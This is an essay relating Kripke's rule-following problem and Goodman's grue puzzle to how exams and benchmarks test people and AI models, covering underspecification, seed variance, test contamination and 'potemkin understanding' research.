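Every sum the person has ever done fits quus as well as it fits plus. Kripke's sceptic doesn't deny that 68 plus 57 is 125, or suggest that the person has a poor memory. The sceptic grants complete knowledge of the person's past behaviour and mental life, and asks which fact makes it true that the person meant plus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that the problem is not about how we know what someone meant. If no fact settles what the person meant, even a perfect observer couldn't find out which rule the person was following, because there would be nothing to find out. Kripke calls this conclusion "insane and intolerable", but thinks it is hard to avoid.

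Nelson Goodman's example is about evidence rather than meaning. An object is grue if someone examines it before a certain future time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. If all emeralds are green, one first examined after t will be green, but if all emeralds are grue, it will be blue. Neither generalisation requires any emerald to change colour. The same observations support both, so something other than the observations must make us prefer "green".

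The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* shows that we can't dismiss "grue" as a rigged word just because its definition mentions a time. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before t and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise, so "green" would look rigged to them. Goodman favoured "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many more past predictions. This describes how we choose, but it doesn't show that the choice is likely to be right.

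An examiner who expects the next answer to be right because the last fifty were is in the same position as someone who expects the next emerald to be green because all the emeralds seen so far were. The fifty right answers fit both the rule "always right" and the rule "right until the questions change".

### Dispositions, simplicity and agreement

One reply to the sceptic is that what people mean depends on what they would say, and not only on what they have said. Someone who means plus is disposed to answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57, even if nobody ever asks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out three problems with this reply:

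- **Finitude.** Some numbers are so long that a person would die before taking them in. Nobody is disposed to add them correctly, so a version of quus that differs from plus only for those numbers fits everyone's dispositions.
- **Error.** Someone who always forgets to carry is disposed to answer 28 to 19 + 19. If dispositions fix meaning, this person means some other function by "plus" and has answered correctly.
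- **Normativity.** Dispositions concern what people would say, whereas meaning plus seems to settle what they ought to say.

Simon Blackburn answers the first problem by comparing a person to a glass. A glass is disposed to break if struck on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. In the same way, a person might be disposed to add numbers that they will never reach. Paul Boghossian replies that the glass would not have to change to break on Alpha Centauri, but a person would need something like a brain the size of the universe to handle the longest numbers. With a brain like that, the person could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, and nobody thinks this shows that they have a talent for chess now.

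Jared Warren addresses the error problem by counting only what people say in normal conditions, when they are clear-headed and nothing interferes with their thinking. But a clear-headed person who meant quus and kept giving ordinary sums by mistake would have the same dispositions as someone who meant plus. It is hard to rule this person out without assuming that the speaker means plus, which is what Warren set out to explain.

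Dispositions probably don't fully answer the sceptic's challenge, but they give testers most of what they need. Kripke's original quus differs from plus at 68 + 57, so a tester can rule it out with that one question. The versions that no possible question could rule out differ from plus only on sums that nobody will ever need to answer.

Another reply is that plus is simpler than quus. Kripke objected that people just know what they mean by "plus" and don't discover it by looking for the simplest explanation of their past answers. David Lewis gave the idea a firmer basis by arguing that some properties are more natural than others, whatever language we speak. All cases of adding are alike in a way that cases of quadding are not, and Lewis wrote that "quadding is worse by a disjunction", meaning the "or else 5" in its definition. The most natural rule that fits someone's usage is then the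 best candidate for what they mean. Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness could cover both the colours of stones and functions on numbers. Lewis's account also makes it puzzling that speakers have any special authority about their own meaning, since they have none about the structure of the world.

Testers routinely prefer the simplest rule that fits a learner's answers, and they are right to reject quus on that basis. But they are assuming that the simpler rule is the correct one, and when a learner's wrong rule is a shortcut, the same preference favours the wrong rule. For example, ignoring the carried digit is simpler than carrying it, and matching words is simpler than working out the grammar of a sentence.

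Kripke, answering on Wittgenstein's behalf, gives up the search for a fact that settles what someone means. People may say that someone means addition if that person's answers agree with the community's often enough, especially in easy cases, and if the mistakes aren't bizarre. This practice is useful even if no such fact supports it, because a customer who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts the same way. At some point people run out of reasons for applying a rule as they do, and they obey it "blindly", in Wittgenstein's word.

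The most serious objection is that the community's standard is itself a rule. If no facts settle what a rule requires, then none settle what counts as agreeing with the community, and the sceptic can raise the same doubt about the word "agree". The proposal is still a fairly accurate account of what examiners do. They compare a candidate's answers with the accepted ones in a number of cases and, if the answers match, credit the candidate with understanding the subject. But this doesn't guarantee that the candidate's later answers will match too.

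### Rival rules that someone might really follow

The sceptical problem applies equally to a professor of mathematics, a child, a chimpanzee and a computer, so it gives no reason to doubt one of them more than another. Anyone who denied that a machine was adding because it might be computing quus would have to deny that the professor was adding too.

In practice, the problem arises when a test doesn't separate the right rule from a rival that the learner could easily have picked up. For example, a child who forgets to carry still gets 12 + 10, 31 + 45 and 22 + 57 right, so a teacher who set only sums like these couldn't tell that child from one who can add. Children really do make this mistake, so the example doesn't depend on inventing a strange function. Experienced teachers know most of the likely misunderstandings in their subject, which makes exams for people easier to design.

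Scientific models can have the same problem without anyone making a mistake. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, illustrate it with a standard model of an epidemic. The model has two unknowns, the rate β at which infected people pass on the disease and the number of days D for which they stay infectious. Early in an epidemic nearly everyone is still susceptible, and the number of cases grows at a rate of

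β − 1/D

Early case counts determine only the difference between the transmission rate, β, and the recovery rate, 1/D, where D is the average length of infection. Cases grow at a rate of 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 per day and D is 10 days, but also if β is 0.7 per day and D is 2 days. Both models would therefore fit the first weeks of data equally well, although about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first and less than 5% in the second. Which model a researcher ends up with may depend on the fitting program's starting value for D.

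### A hundred copies of one model

Researchers can study this directly with neural networks, because they can train the same network many times on the same data and compare what it learns. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, did this with BERT, a language model released by Google in 2018. BERT is tiny by current standards, so the result is not a guide to what AI can do now, but few experiments have shown the logical point so clearly.

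McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All the copies started from the same pretrained version of BERT. They differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random starting values of a small final component, which turns BERT's output into one of the three labels.

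By the usual standards, the 100 copies behaved alike. On 9,815 new pairs from the same source, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average, and all 100 labelled 6,526 of the pairs correctly.

The researchers then used a second test, HANS, which they had built around rules that a model might learn instead of grammar. One such rule is that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This works surprisingly often in ordinary text, but it fails for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like these, with the subject and object swapped, the copies scored from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, while guessing would have scored 50%. On pairs with an added phrase, such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", they scored from 4% to 76%.

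A copy that got every swapped pair wrong and one that got two thirds of them right performed almost identically on the standard test. None of the copies had mastered the grammar, but they failed to different degrees and in different ways. They all did badly on passive sentences, getting at most 4% of pairs like "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers" right.

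*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes follow-up work on the same 100 copies. They fall into two groups, one that makes some use of grammar and another that treats a sentence more like a bag of words. The groups also occupy separate regions of parameter space, which makes it harder to explain the spread as slight noise around one rule.

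D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in many other kinds of model. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on new data from the same source as the training data. They retrained each model several times with small arbitrary changes, usually a different random seed (the number that determines the computer's random choices). After checking that the resulting models had nearly equal standard scores, they gave them a stress test with a different kind of input.

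Fifty copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 averaged 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs barely helped predict how it would rank on the pixelated ones. A much larger classifier was more accurate on both, but its copies' scores also varied far more on the pixelated photographs than on the ordinary ones.

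Some of the examples had practical stakes. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease performed alike on images from familiar types of camera, but varied more on a type missing from their training data. In a task of matching pronouns to nouns, 100 versions of a larger BERT scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but differed widely in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about jobs. The evidence was weaker for a model that classifies skin conditions. Its accuracy varied between copies for some skin types, but chance could explain the variation for most of those types.

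D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the wrong rule improves predictions on the training data. For example, one skin cancer model relied on ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. Those marks helped to predict the diagnosis in the training images, so every well-trained copy would tend to use them. In an underspecified case, the wrong rule fits the training data about as well as the right one, and chance determines which copies learn it.

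### What later work found

Better models soon passed the test that BERT had failed. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) reports that two later models, DeBERTa-v3 and T5-11B, scored 98% to 99% on the same-words part of HANS. Size alone may not explain this, since *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites an earlier finding that GPT-3 did about as well on HANS as the much smaller RoBERTa after the same training. BERT still does poorly with ordinary training. In *UNMASK* (2026), copies trained this way averaged 84.6% on the standard test but 9.5% on the hardest same-words pairs. Training that discouraged shortcuts raised the average on those pairs to 54%, but the copies still differed widely.

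Success on HANS rules out one rival rule, but researchers have since found rival rules in other tasks. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The question examples in training fitted both the correct English rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and a rule that moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The two rules give different results for a sentence like "My unicorn that does sing doesn't move", which the second rule turns into "Does my unicorn that sing doesn't move?"

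The researchers trained 80 copies for each setting. In one setting, most of the six-layer networks scored 100% on the sentences that separate the rules, but a few scored 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule. Three-layer networks clustered around 70% because they applied neither rule consistently. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) found that some networks never settle on either rule in this task. Their scores on the separating sentences went up and down throughout training, while those on familiar sentences stayed steady.

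Zhao and colleagues also produced networks that behaved much like Wittgenstein's pupil. They trained the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds for each network size. At many sizes, the networks split into those that mostly succeeded on the longer numbers and those that mostly failed. Single-layer networks added perfectly within the trained range but never managed the longer numbers. The share that succeeded rose with network size until most networks did.

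This fits other evidence that scale makes learners more alike. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared language models that differed only in their seed. The larger models' predictions became more similar late in training, while the smallest models' never did. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tested three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena under 96 training conditions and found that most results hardly depended on the seed.

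Seeds can still matter in bigger models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three runs that used the same recipe to train a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. Two runs scored about 76% and the third 68.7%, a larger gap than any deliberate change to the recipe had produced. Three runs are too few to say how often this happens, and hardly anyone can afford to train a hundred copies of a large model from scratch. *PolyPythias* (2025), by van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, is a collection of 50 training runs made for this kind of study, but its largest models have only 410 million parameters. It is therefore mostly unknown how much the rules learned by the strongest current models depend on luck.

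Further questions can separate two rules that give different answers somewhere, but they may not help when two systems give nearly the same answers by different processes. Centaur is a language model trained on more than ten million choices that people made in psychology experiments. Its developers presented it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) looked at one of these experiments, in which people make two choices in a row to win rewards. Other language models without Centaur's training, given only a description of the task, predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. A good match with human choices is therefore weak evidence that Centaur makes its choices as people do.

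### What a random sample guarantees

None of this means that a finite test proves nothing. Statistics can't show which rule a candidate follows, but it can limit how often the candidate would go wrong. Imagine all the questions that an examiner might ask, and a candidate who can answer 95% of them. If the examiner picks questions at random, the chance of full marks is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 for 20 questions
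0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006 for 100 questions

A candidate with gaps in 5% of the subject will get a perfect score on the short test more than a third of the time, but on the long one only about once in 170 attempts.

The examiner can also use a perfect score to set an upper limit on the candidate's likely error rate. If the true error rate is e, the chance of 100 right answers out of 100 is (1 − e)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when e is about 3%. So after a perfect score the examiner can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3%, meaning that if the true rate were higher, a perfect score would occur less than 5% of the time. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 questions without a mistake.

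The calculation doesn't depend on how the candidate works, so it holds for a person, a network or Kripke's quadder, and it can be used without answering the sceptic. But the questions must be a random sample of the ones the examiner cares about. If the person who forgets to carry adds two random numbers below 1,000, the answer will be right about 30% of the time, because about 30% of these sums need no carrying into the next column. The chance of getting 20 such random sums right is about 1 in 24 billion. But if the teacher happens to choose only sums without carrying, the person will get them all right, however many there are.

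The guarantee also covers only the population from which the examiner drew the questions. An examiner who asked a million random sums with numbers below 57 would learn nothing about how the candidate would answer 68 + 57. D'Amour and colleagues similarly describe a standard test as a guarantee about average performance on future data from the same source. In McCoy and colleagues' experiment, 9,815 questions were enough to measure a copy's accuracy on MNLI-style pairs to within about 0.7 percentage points. That figure was reliable, but a copy could still score anywhere from 0% to 66% on swapped subjects and objects. Even within one population, an average can hide a rare kind of failure. If one question in a thousand depends on a certain point of grammar, a candidate who always gets it wrong loses only a tenth of a percentage point.

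Many language models generate text partly at random, so they may answer the same question differently when asked again. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) ran models 30 times on the same tasks and found so much overlap between their scores that a single run could reverse the ranking of two models. One pass through a test therefore covers only a sample of the answers a model could give, as well as a sample of the questions it could be asked.

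### When the questions are not fresh

The questions must also be fresh, meaning that they influenced neither the candidate nor the choice of candidate. Developers can break this condition without training a model on the test questions. If they train many versions and keep the one with the best score, they are partly selecting for luck. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes 1,000 training runs of BERT on a task about whether two sentences mean the same thing. The top 15% on one set of questions beat the average by only 0.09% on a second set.

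Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in what the test-taker learned from, does more damage. Suppose a candidate has memorised the answers to a share s of the test and can answer a share p of all other questions. The expected score is

s + (1 − s)p

A candidate who has mastered half of the subject and memorised 80% of the test will score about 90%. One who has memorised the whole test will score 100%, even after mastering none of the subject. A perfect score on 100 questions then sets no limit on the candidate's error rate across the subject, because the score would be the same whatever that rate was. Longer tests don't help if the additional questions have leaked too.

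Most companies don't publish their models' training data, so outsiders can rarely search it for test questions. They can instead write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score drops. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote more than a thousand new problems to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a public set of primary-school maths problems. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and models that were more likely to reproduce the old problems word for word tended to drop further. But the strongest models of the time lost little or nothing, and even the models with the largest drops solved many of the new problems. Memorised questions had inflated some of the scores but didn't account for most of the right answers.

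A comparison like this holds only for the models in it. The new problems were fresh because Scale AI had kept them private. If someone posts them online, they may become training data for later models, which could then answer from memory. The problems would no longer be a fair sample for those models, even if they remained one for older models.

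## Why exams work on people, and whether they work on machines

A random sample of questions supports conclusions only about more questions of the same kind. Examiners usually want to conclude more than that. They tend to choose questions that catch the mistakes they expect people to make, such as forgetting to carry a digit, rather than choosing at random.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a formal account of why exams work on people, and asks whether they also work on language models. AI developers often test their models with questions from school and medical licensing exams and maths competitions. A person who passes a well-designed exam in game theory almost certainly understands the basics of game theory. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that we can conclude the same about a model only if models misunderstand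 game theory in the ways that people do.

### Keystone sets

The account covers concepts, which are rules for sorting things, but not single facts such as the year of Abraham Lincoln's birth. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that assigns a value to every piece of text relevant to the concept, including possible examples and definitions. The value is 1 if the text is valid under that interpretation and 0 if it is not. One interpretation, g, is correct. H is the set of all interpretations that a human might have, so every member of H except g is a human misunderstanding.

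A keystone set S is a small set of questions that no human who misunderstands the concept would answer entirely correctly. In symbols:

if f is in H, and f(x) = g(x) for every x in S, then f = g

The set also has to be minimal, which means that it would stop working if the examiner dropped any question.

Suppose a haiku is any poem of three lines with 5, 7 and 5 syllables, and people misunderstand this in only three ways. Some think the pattern is 5-8-5, some accept any three lines with 17 syllables in total, and some think a haiku must also be about nature. An examiner can ask whether each of three poems is a haiku.

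| Interpretation | Frog poem (5-7-5) | Autumn poem (6-5-6) | Tax poem (5-7-5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | yes | no | yes |
| 5-8-5 | no | no | no |
| Any 17 syllables in three lines | yes | yes | yes |
| 5-7-5 and about nature | yes | no | no |

People who believe in 5-8-5 and people who insist on nature misjudge the tax poem, while those who count only the total misjudge the autumn poem. These two poems form a keystone set, and the frog poem adds nothing to it.

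A keystone set never needs more questions than there are misunderstandings, because each question has to expose at least one that the others miss. If people could hold any interpretation at all, two questions would achieve almost nothing, since 2⁹⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰ ways to sort a hundred poems into haiku and other poems agree with the correct rule about any given two. Short exams therefore depend on people holding very few of the possible interpretations. For example, maths teachers don't set questions to catch pupils who mean quus by "plus", because no pupil does.

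Let M be the set of interpretations that a language model might have. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystone sets are valid for models if M equals H. But it is enough for every misunderstanding in M to also be in H, because an exam is no less reliable if some human mistakes never occur in models.

But suppose a model applies the 5-7-5 rule and also accepts any poem with the heading "Haiku", because that heading nearly always came before a haiku in its training text. It would judge the tax and autumn poems correctly, but it would also accept a limerick with that heading. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. A potemkin is any question about a concept that a model gets wrong after answering the keystone questions correctly.

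This account leaves out luck and slips. Someone who tosses a coin for each answer will pass the two-poem exam one time in four, and someone who knows what a haiku is may still miscount a syllable. In real exams, examiners allow for both by asking more questions than they would otherwise need and setting the pass mark below 100%. The account assumes that every answer reveals the test-taker's interpretation, so it can't separate a slip in performance from a lack of competence.

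### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for potemkins by using definitions as keystones, reasoning that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands what one is. They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques, nine came from game theory and eleven were psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy.

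Each model defined every concept, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. They then gave the models three kinds of task:

- **Classifying:** deciding whether something is an example of the concept. The examples included poems from recent competitions, games written by economics PhD students, and Reddit posts by people asking whether they were overreacting.
- **Generating:** writing an example that meets extra conditions, such as being about friendship and including the word "gravity".
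- **Editing:** changing an example so that it fits the concept or no longer fits it.

After models defined a concept correctly, their failure rates were 0.55 for classifying examples, 0.40 for generating them and 0.40 for editing them. In one case GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote a line that broke it, and then correctly judged that the words did not rhyme.

The figure of 0.55 means that the models got about 28% of the classifications wrong. A coin toss gets half of all yes-or-no questions right, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the share of wrong answers to make 1 stand for chance. They state that they doubled only the classification figures, so some readers are wrong to halve the other two rates as well, which gives 20% for each. The detailed results confirm this. Gemini 2.0's failure rate for generating game theory examples was 1.00, with a standard error of zero.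 It must have failed every time, because a model that had failed half the time would have a standard error above zero.

Some of these tasks were hard for reasons other than the concept. One asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs, with no number repeated, in which a specified number of outcomes were Pareto optimal (no player could do better without another doing worse). Someone could understand Pareto optimality and still get this wrong. Each model also had only one attempt to generate an example of each concept, so Gemini's rate of 1.00 comes from about nine attempts.

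### Checking a model against itself

A person who thinks haiku follow a 5-8-5 pattern will write 5-8-5 poems and accept them as haiku. To test whether models were consistent in the same way, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine of them to write true and false examples of each concept. In a separate conversation, they asked the same model whether each one was a true example. The answer contradicted what the model had been asked to write about 11% of the time, or 0.22 on the doubled scale. The rate was about 32% for GPT-4o but under 2% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Consistency alone doesn't show understanding, since the person who believes in 5-8-5 is consistent too.

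They also used a more general procedure. When a model correctly answered a question from Massive Multitask Language Understanding, they had it write five related questions, answer them and grade its own answers. It also had to put a subtle error into each answer and grade the altered version. The grades were wrong about 31% of the time, or 0.62 on the doubled scale. For example, a Claude model correctly worked out that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It then did not accept its own answer as correct.

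Mancoridis and colleagues call 0.62 a lower bound on the rate of potemkins. A model that disagrees with itself has made a mistake, either as the candidate or as the grader. Other mistakes go unnoticed because the model makes them in both roles. But this is a bound on mistakes, which need not come from misunderstanding the concept. The instructions told the grader to accept an answer only if all of its reasoning was correct, so a strict grader might reject a good answer over a detail. The two procedures also ranked the models quite differently. Claude 3.5 was among the least consistent when judging its own examples, but it had the lowest rate of disagreement when grading its own answers. If both procedures measured how well a model grasps concepts, their rankings should have been more similar.

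### The missing human scores

The main weakness of the experiment is that no group of people did the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes. They chose their examples to illustrate mistakes that people rarely make, so the examples don't show how people would have done overall. For the Reddit posts, three psychologists voted on whether the writer showed a given bias and the majority decided the official answer, so whenever the vote was split, one trained psychologist had given the "wrong" answer.

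Another objection is that a definition may not be a keystone even for people. A student can memorise "three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables" without being able to count syllables. This doesn't refute the general account, which requires only that some set of questions detects every human misunderstanding. But if students also recite definitions they can't use, a model that does the same is failing in a way that people do too.

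Mancoridis and colleagues considered whether one question was too few. They simulated longer exams, in which a model had to define the concept and classify several examples correctly, and then checked whether it got ten more classifications right. The longer exams helped only a little, but ten out of ten is a demanding standard. A model that gets 90% of classifications right will meet it only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

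The experiment shows that a correct definition from one of these models was weak evidence that the model could use the concept. A correct definition from a person is probably better evidence, but the experiment didn't test that.

### Newer models

The models in that experiment are now old. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, applied the same idea to five models from early 2026, using ARC-AGI-1, a public set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In the standard test, the solver then applies the rule to one new grid. Beger and colleagues added five tasks: writing a program for the rule, judging whether new pairs followed it, creating a new pair, repairing a faulty pair, and working backwards from a result to a possible starting grid.

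The models solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles on the standard test, but passed all five of the other tasks on only 21% to 58%. Each model's score dropped by 25 to 52 percentage points. Part of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tasks. A model with an 87% chance of passing each task would pass all five only half the time if the tasks were independent. The change in ranking is more informative. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest score on the standard test, 24 points behind Claude Opus 4.6, but the two did about equally well on the five tasks together.

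Models also wrote correct programs for rules that they then broke in other tasks. When a model with a correct program gave a wrong answer elsewhere, the answer contradicted the program about four times out of five. Beger and colleagues take this as evidence of potemkin understanding. But any wrong answer contradicts a program that captures the rule perfectly, whether the model misunderstood the rule or just slipped while applying it.

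The results also cast doubt on the idea that each test-taker has one interpretation. GPT-5.4 passed all five tasks on 185 of the 400 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 of those puzzles were the same in both runs. If a misunderstanding appears in some runs and not in others, a keystone set can miss it even when the set contains the question that would reveal it.

Beger and colleagues mostly ran the models with little reasoning to save money, so the models might have done better with more. But the models had probably seen the public puzzles in training, and on 50 new puzzles they passed all five tasks only 1% to 8% of the time. The researchers kept a new puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could solve it in the standard way, but they didn't test people on the five tasks, so this study also lacks human scores.

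*Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people on a multiple-choice test of 21 questions about relative motion, which 267 first-year physics students had taken in Italy. The test had never been online, so the models could not have memorised it. The researchers put each question to three models thirty times. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97%, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and GPT-5.2 73%, while the students averaged 62%.

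However, GPT-5.2 got one question about combining velocities wrong all thirty times, although about 84% of the students got it right. The researchers traced the failure to a misreading of the drawing. Wording also affected its answers to another question. When the English translation used the word "comoving", it chose a wrong answer 97% of the time, but when the researchers changed the word to "attached", it was right 80% of the time. They ran these tests with its extended reasoning turned off. With extended reasoning on, its average rose to about 85%.

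Tufino and colleagues also found that each model tended to repeat the same wrong option, whereas the students' wrong answers were more spread out. This difference is less striking than it looks, because asking one model thirty times is more like asking one student thirty times than asking thirty students. The velocity question is better evidence that models and people fail differently, because it tested most students on physics but mainly tested GPT-5.2 on reading a drawing.

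### True and false definitions

If a model tends towards one answer, its score also depends on how often that answer is correct. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each by deleting a phrase or replacing some words. They then asked five models whether each version was correct, testing one both with and without reasoning.

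The models caught between 63% and 96% of the false definitions but accepted only 16% to 75% of the true ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because the true definitions were probably in the training data and the errors in the false ones were subtle.

| | True definitions accepted | False definitions rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 16% | 96% | 56% |
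| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33% | 96% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75% | 63% | 69% |
| Rejecting everything | 0% | 100% | 50% |

GPT-5.2 without reasoning would have come first and Opus 4.6 last in an exam with only false definitions, and they would have swapped places if all the definitions had been true.

Ejaz and colleagues conclude that the models have only a superficial grasp of how the terms relate. They read samples of the models' explanations for rejecting true definitions, and most models had usually invented a fault. GPT-5.2 with reasoning was an exception, as 62% of its criticisms were accurate but too strict.

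But the prompt may provide a simpler explanation. As printed in the paper, it has a space for the definition and none for the term. If the models never saw the term, they had to judge a definition without knowing what it was supposed to define, and "incorrect" was often a reasonable answer. No software engineers did the task for comparison, and Ejaz and colleagues accept that people would also find some of the missing phrases hard to notice. The study is therefore better evidence that most of these models tend to answer "incorrect" than that they misunderstand the terms. If the older models had a similar tendency, it would explain some of the correct answers that they marked wrong when grading themselves.

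### Strange intelligence

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel 2026) argues that we should expect AI systems to have strengths and weaknesses that don't follow the human pattern. It defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are so many possible goals and environments that any way of combining them into a single score would be arbitrary. An intelligence is familiar to the degree that it resembles ours in how it behaves or works, and strange to the degree that it doesn't. A dog's intelligence is more familiar to us than an octopus's, but even an octopus has to find food and a mate. AI systems don't have even that in common with us, so a system may do something brilliantly and then make an error that hardly any person would make.

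If so, neither a high score nor a ridiculous mistake generalises as it would in a person. People who do well on IQ tests may tend to have certain other abilities, but that is at best a correlation found in one species. A high score doesn't show that a machine has those abilities, and a ridiculous mistake doesn't show that it lacks intelligence in general.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is image classifiers, which sometimes mislabel a picture after changes too small for people to see. In 2015 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues said these errors suggested that the classifiers had not learned the real concepts, and compared them to a "Potemkin village", a metaphor Mancoridis and colleagues also used ten years later. But in 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers were responding consistently to features in the pictures that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare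 the mistakes to optical illusions, which fool nearly everyone, though nobody treats them as proof that humans are unintelligent.

Mancoridis and colleagues would agree with Chilson and Schwitzgebel that passing a human exam proves less about a machine than about a person, but they differ over what a later failure shows. For Mancoridis and colleagues, understanding a concept means having exactly the correct interpretation, so a single wrong verdict that isn't a slip rules it out. By that standard few people understand any concept, because almost everyone would misjudge some unusual case of it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's idea of a blind spot fits isolated errors better, but it is less convincing for a model that defines concepts correctly and then gets 28% to 40% of the tasks wrong.

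A machine's success on one task can also predict its success on others, and researchers can measure how strongly. In Beger and colleagues' experiment, models passed all five tasks on the public puzzles 7 to 19 percentage points more often than they would have if their results on the tasks had been independent. Some of this difference arises because easy puzzles are easy in every form.

### Validating an exam for a machine

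To build a keystone set for machines, an examiner would need to know how machines can misunderstand the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues' set M covers any possible language model, so it is far too broad to list. An examiner could instead look for one model's typical errors and write questions to catch them, as teachers do for their pupils. McCoy and colleagues gave BERT such a test, but tests like this catch only the misunderstandings somebody has thought of.

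Psychologists have a statistical way to check whether a test works alike in two groups. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that nobody should interpret machines' scores on human tests in the human way without this check. In its simplest form, it assumes that

score on a question = a + b × ability + error

Here b is how strongly the score depends on the ability, and a is how easy the question is for other reasons. The test has measurement invariance if a and b are the same for both groups on every question. Otherwise, we can expect a person and a machine with equal ability to get different scores. The velocity question probably fails this check, because the drawing made it much harder for GPT-5.2 than for students who knew no more physics.

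Researchers can estimate a and b from answers alone, but the answers must come from many different machines, not repeated runs of one model. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) adds other checks that psychologists use on tests for people. One is whether the score stays the same when the questions are reworded, and GPT-5.2's trouble with "comoving" shows why this check matters. Others are whether related tests agree as theory predicts, and whether the score matches the model's behaviour in real tasks.

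An examiner would therefore need to know how often a machine that passes the exam fails at the work the exam is meant to predict, and whether its errors persist when the wording or settings change. Generations of teachers and employers have learned much of this about people, and it stays useful because next year's students will misunderstand fractions in much the same ways as this year's. What examiners learn about a model may not hold for the next version, or even after a change of settings. When Tufino and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 a question about liquid on a slope, it scored 7% with reasoning turned off and 90% with reasoning set to "high". Validating an exam for each new model would mean testing that model on a wide range of real tasks, which is the work a short exam normally saves.

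## Transfer tests on unfamiliar questions

An examiner who can't list every way a machine might misunderstand a subject can still test one suspicion at a time. Suppose a teacher suspects that a pupil adds whenever a problem contains the word "more". This is a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the test for reasons unrelated to the subject. The teacher can ask a question on which the shortcut and the real principle give different answers, such as "Tom has 8 marbles, which is 3 more than Ann has. How many does Ann have?" A pupil who answers 11 is probably using the shortcut, while one who answers 5 isn't using it on this question.

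What psychologists call a transfer test applies a familiar principle to a new situation, so that remembered answers no longer fit. One such question can reveal more than many ordinary ones. A pupil using a shortcut that works on 99% of the problems in a textbook will usually get 20 randomly chosen ones right, but a single problem from the other 1% will expose the shortcut.

### Five ways to change a question

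The practice questions come from a source P and the test questions from a source Q. Each source gives every possible question some probability of turning up. The test questions are in-distribution if Q is the same as P, and out-of-distribution if it differs.

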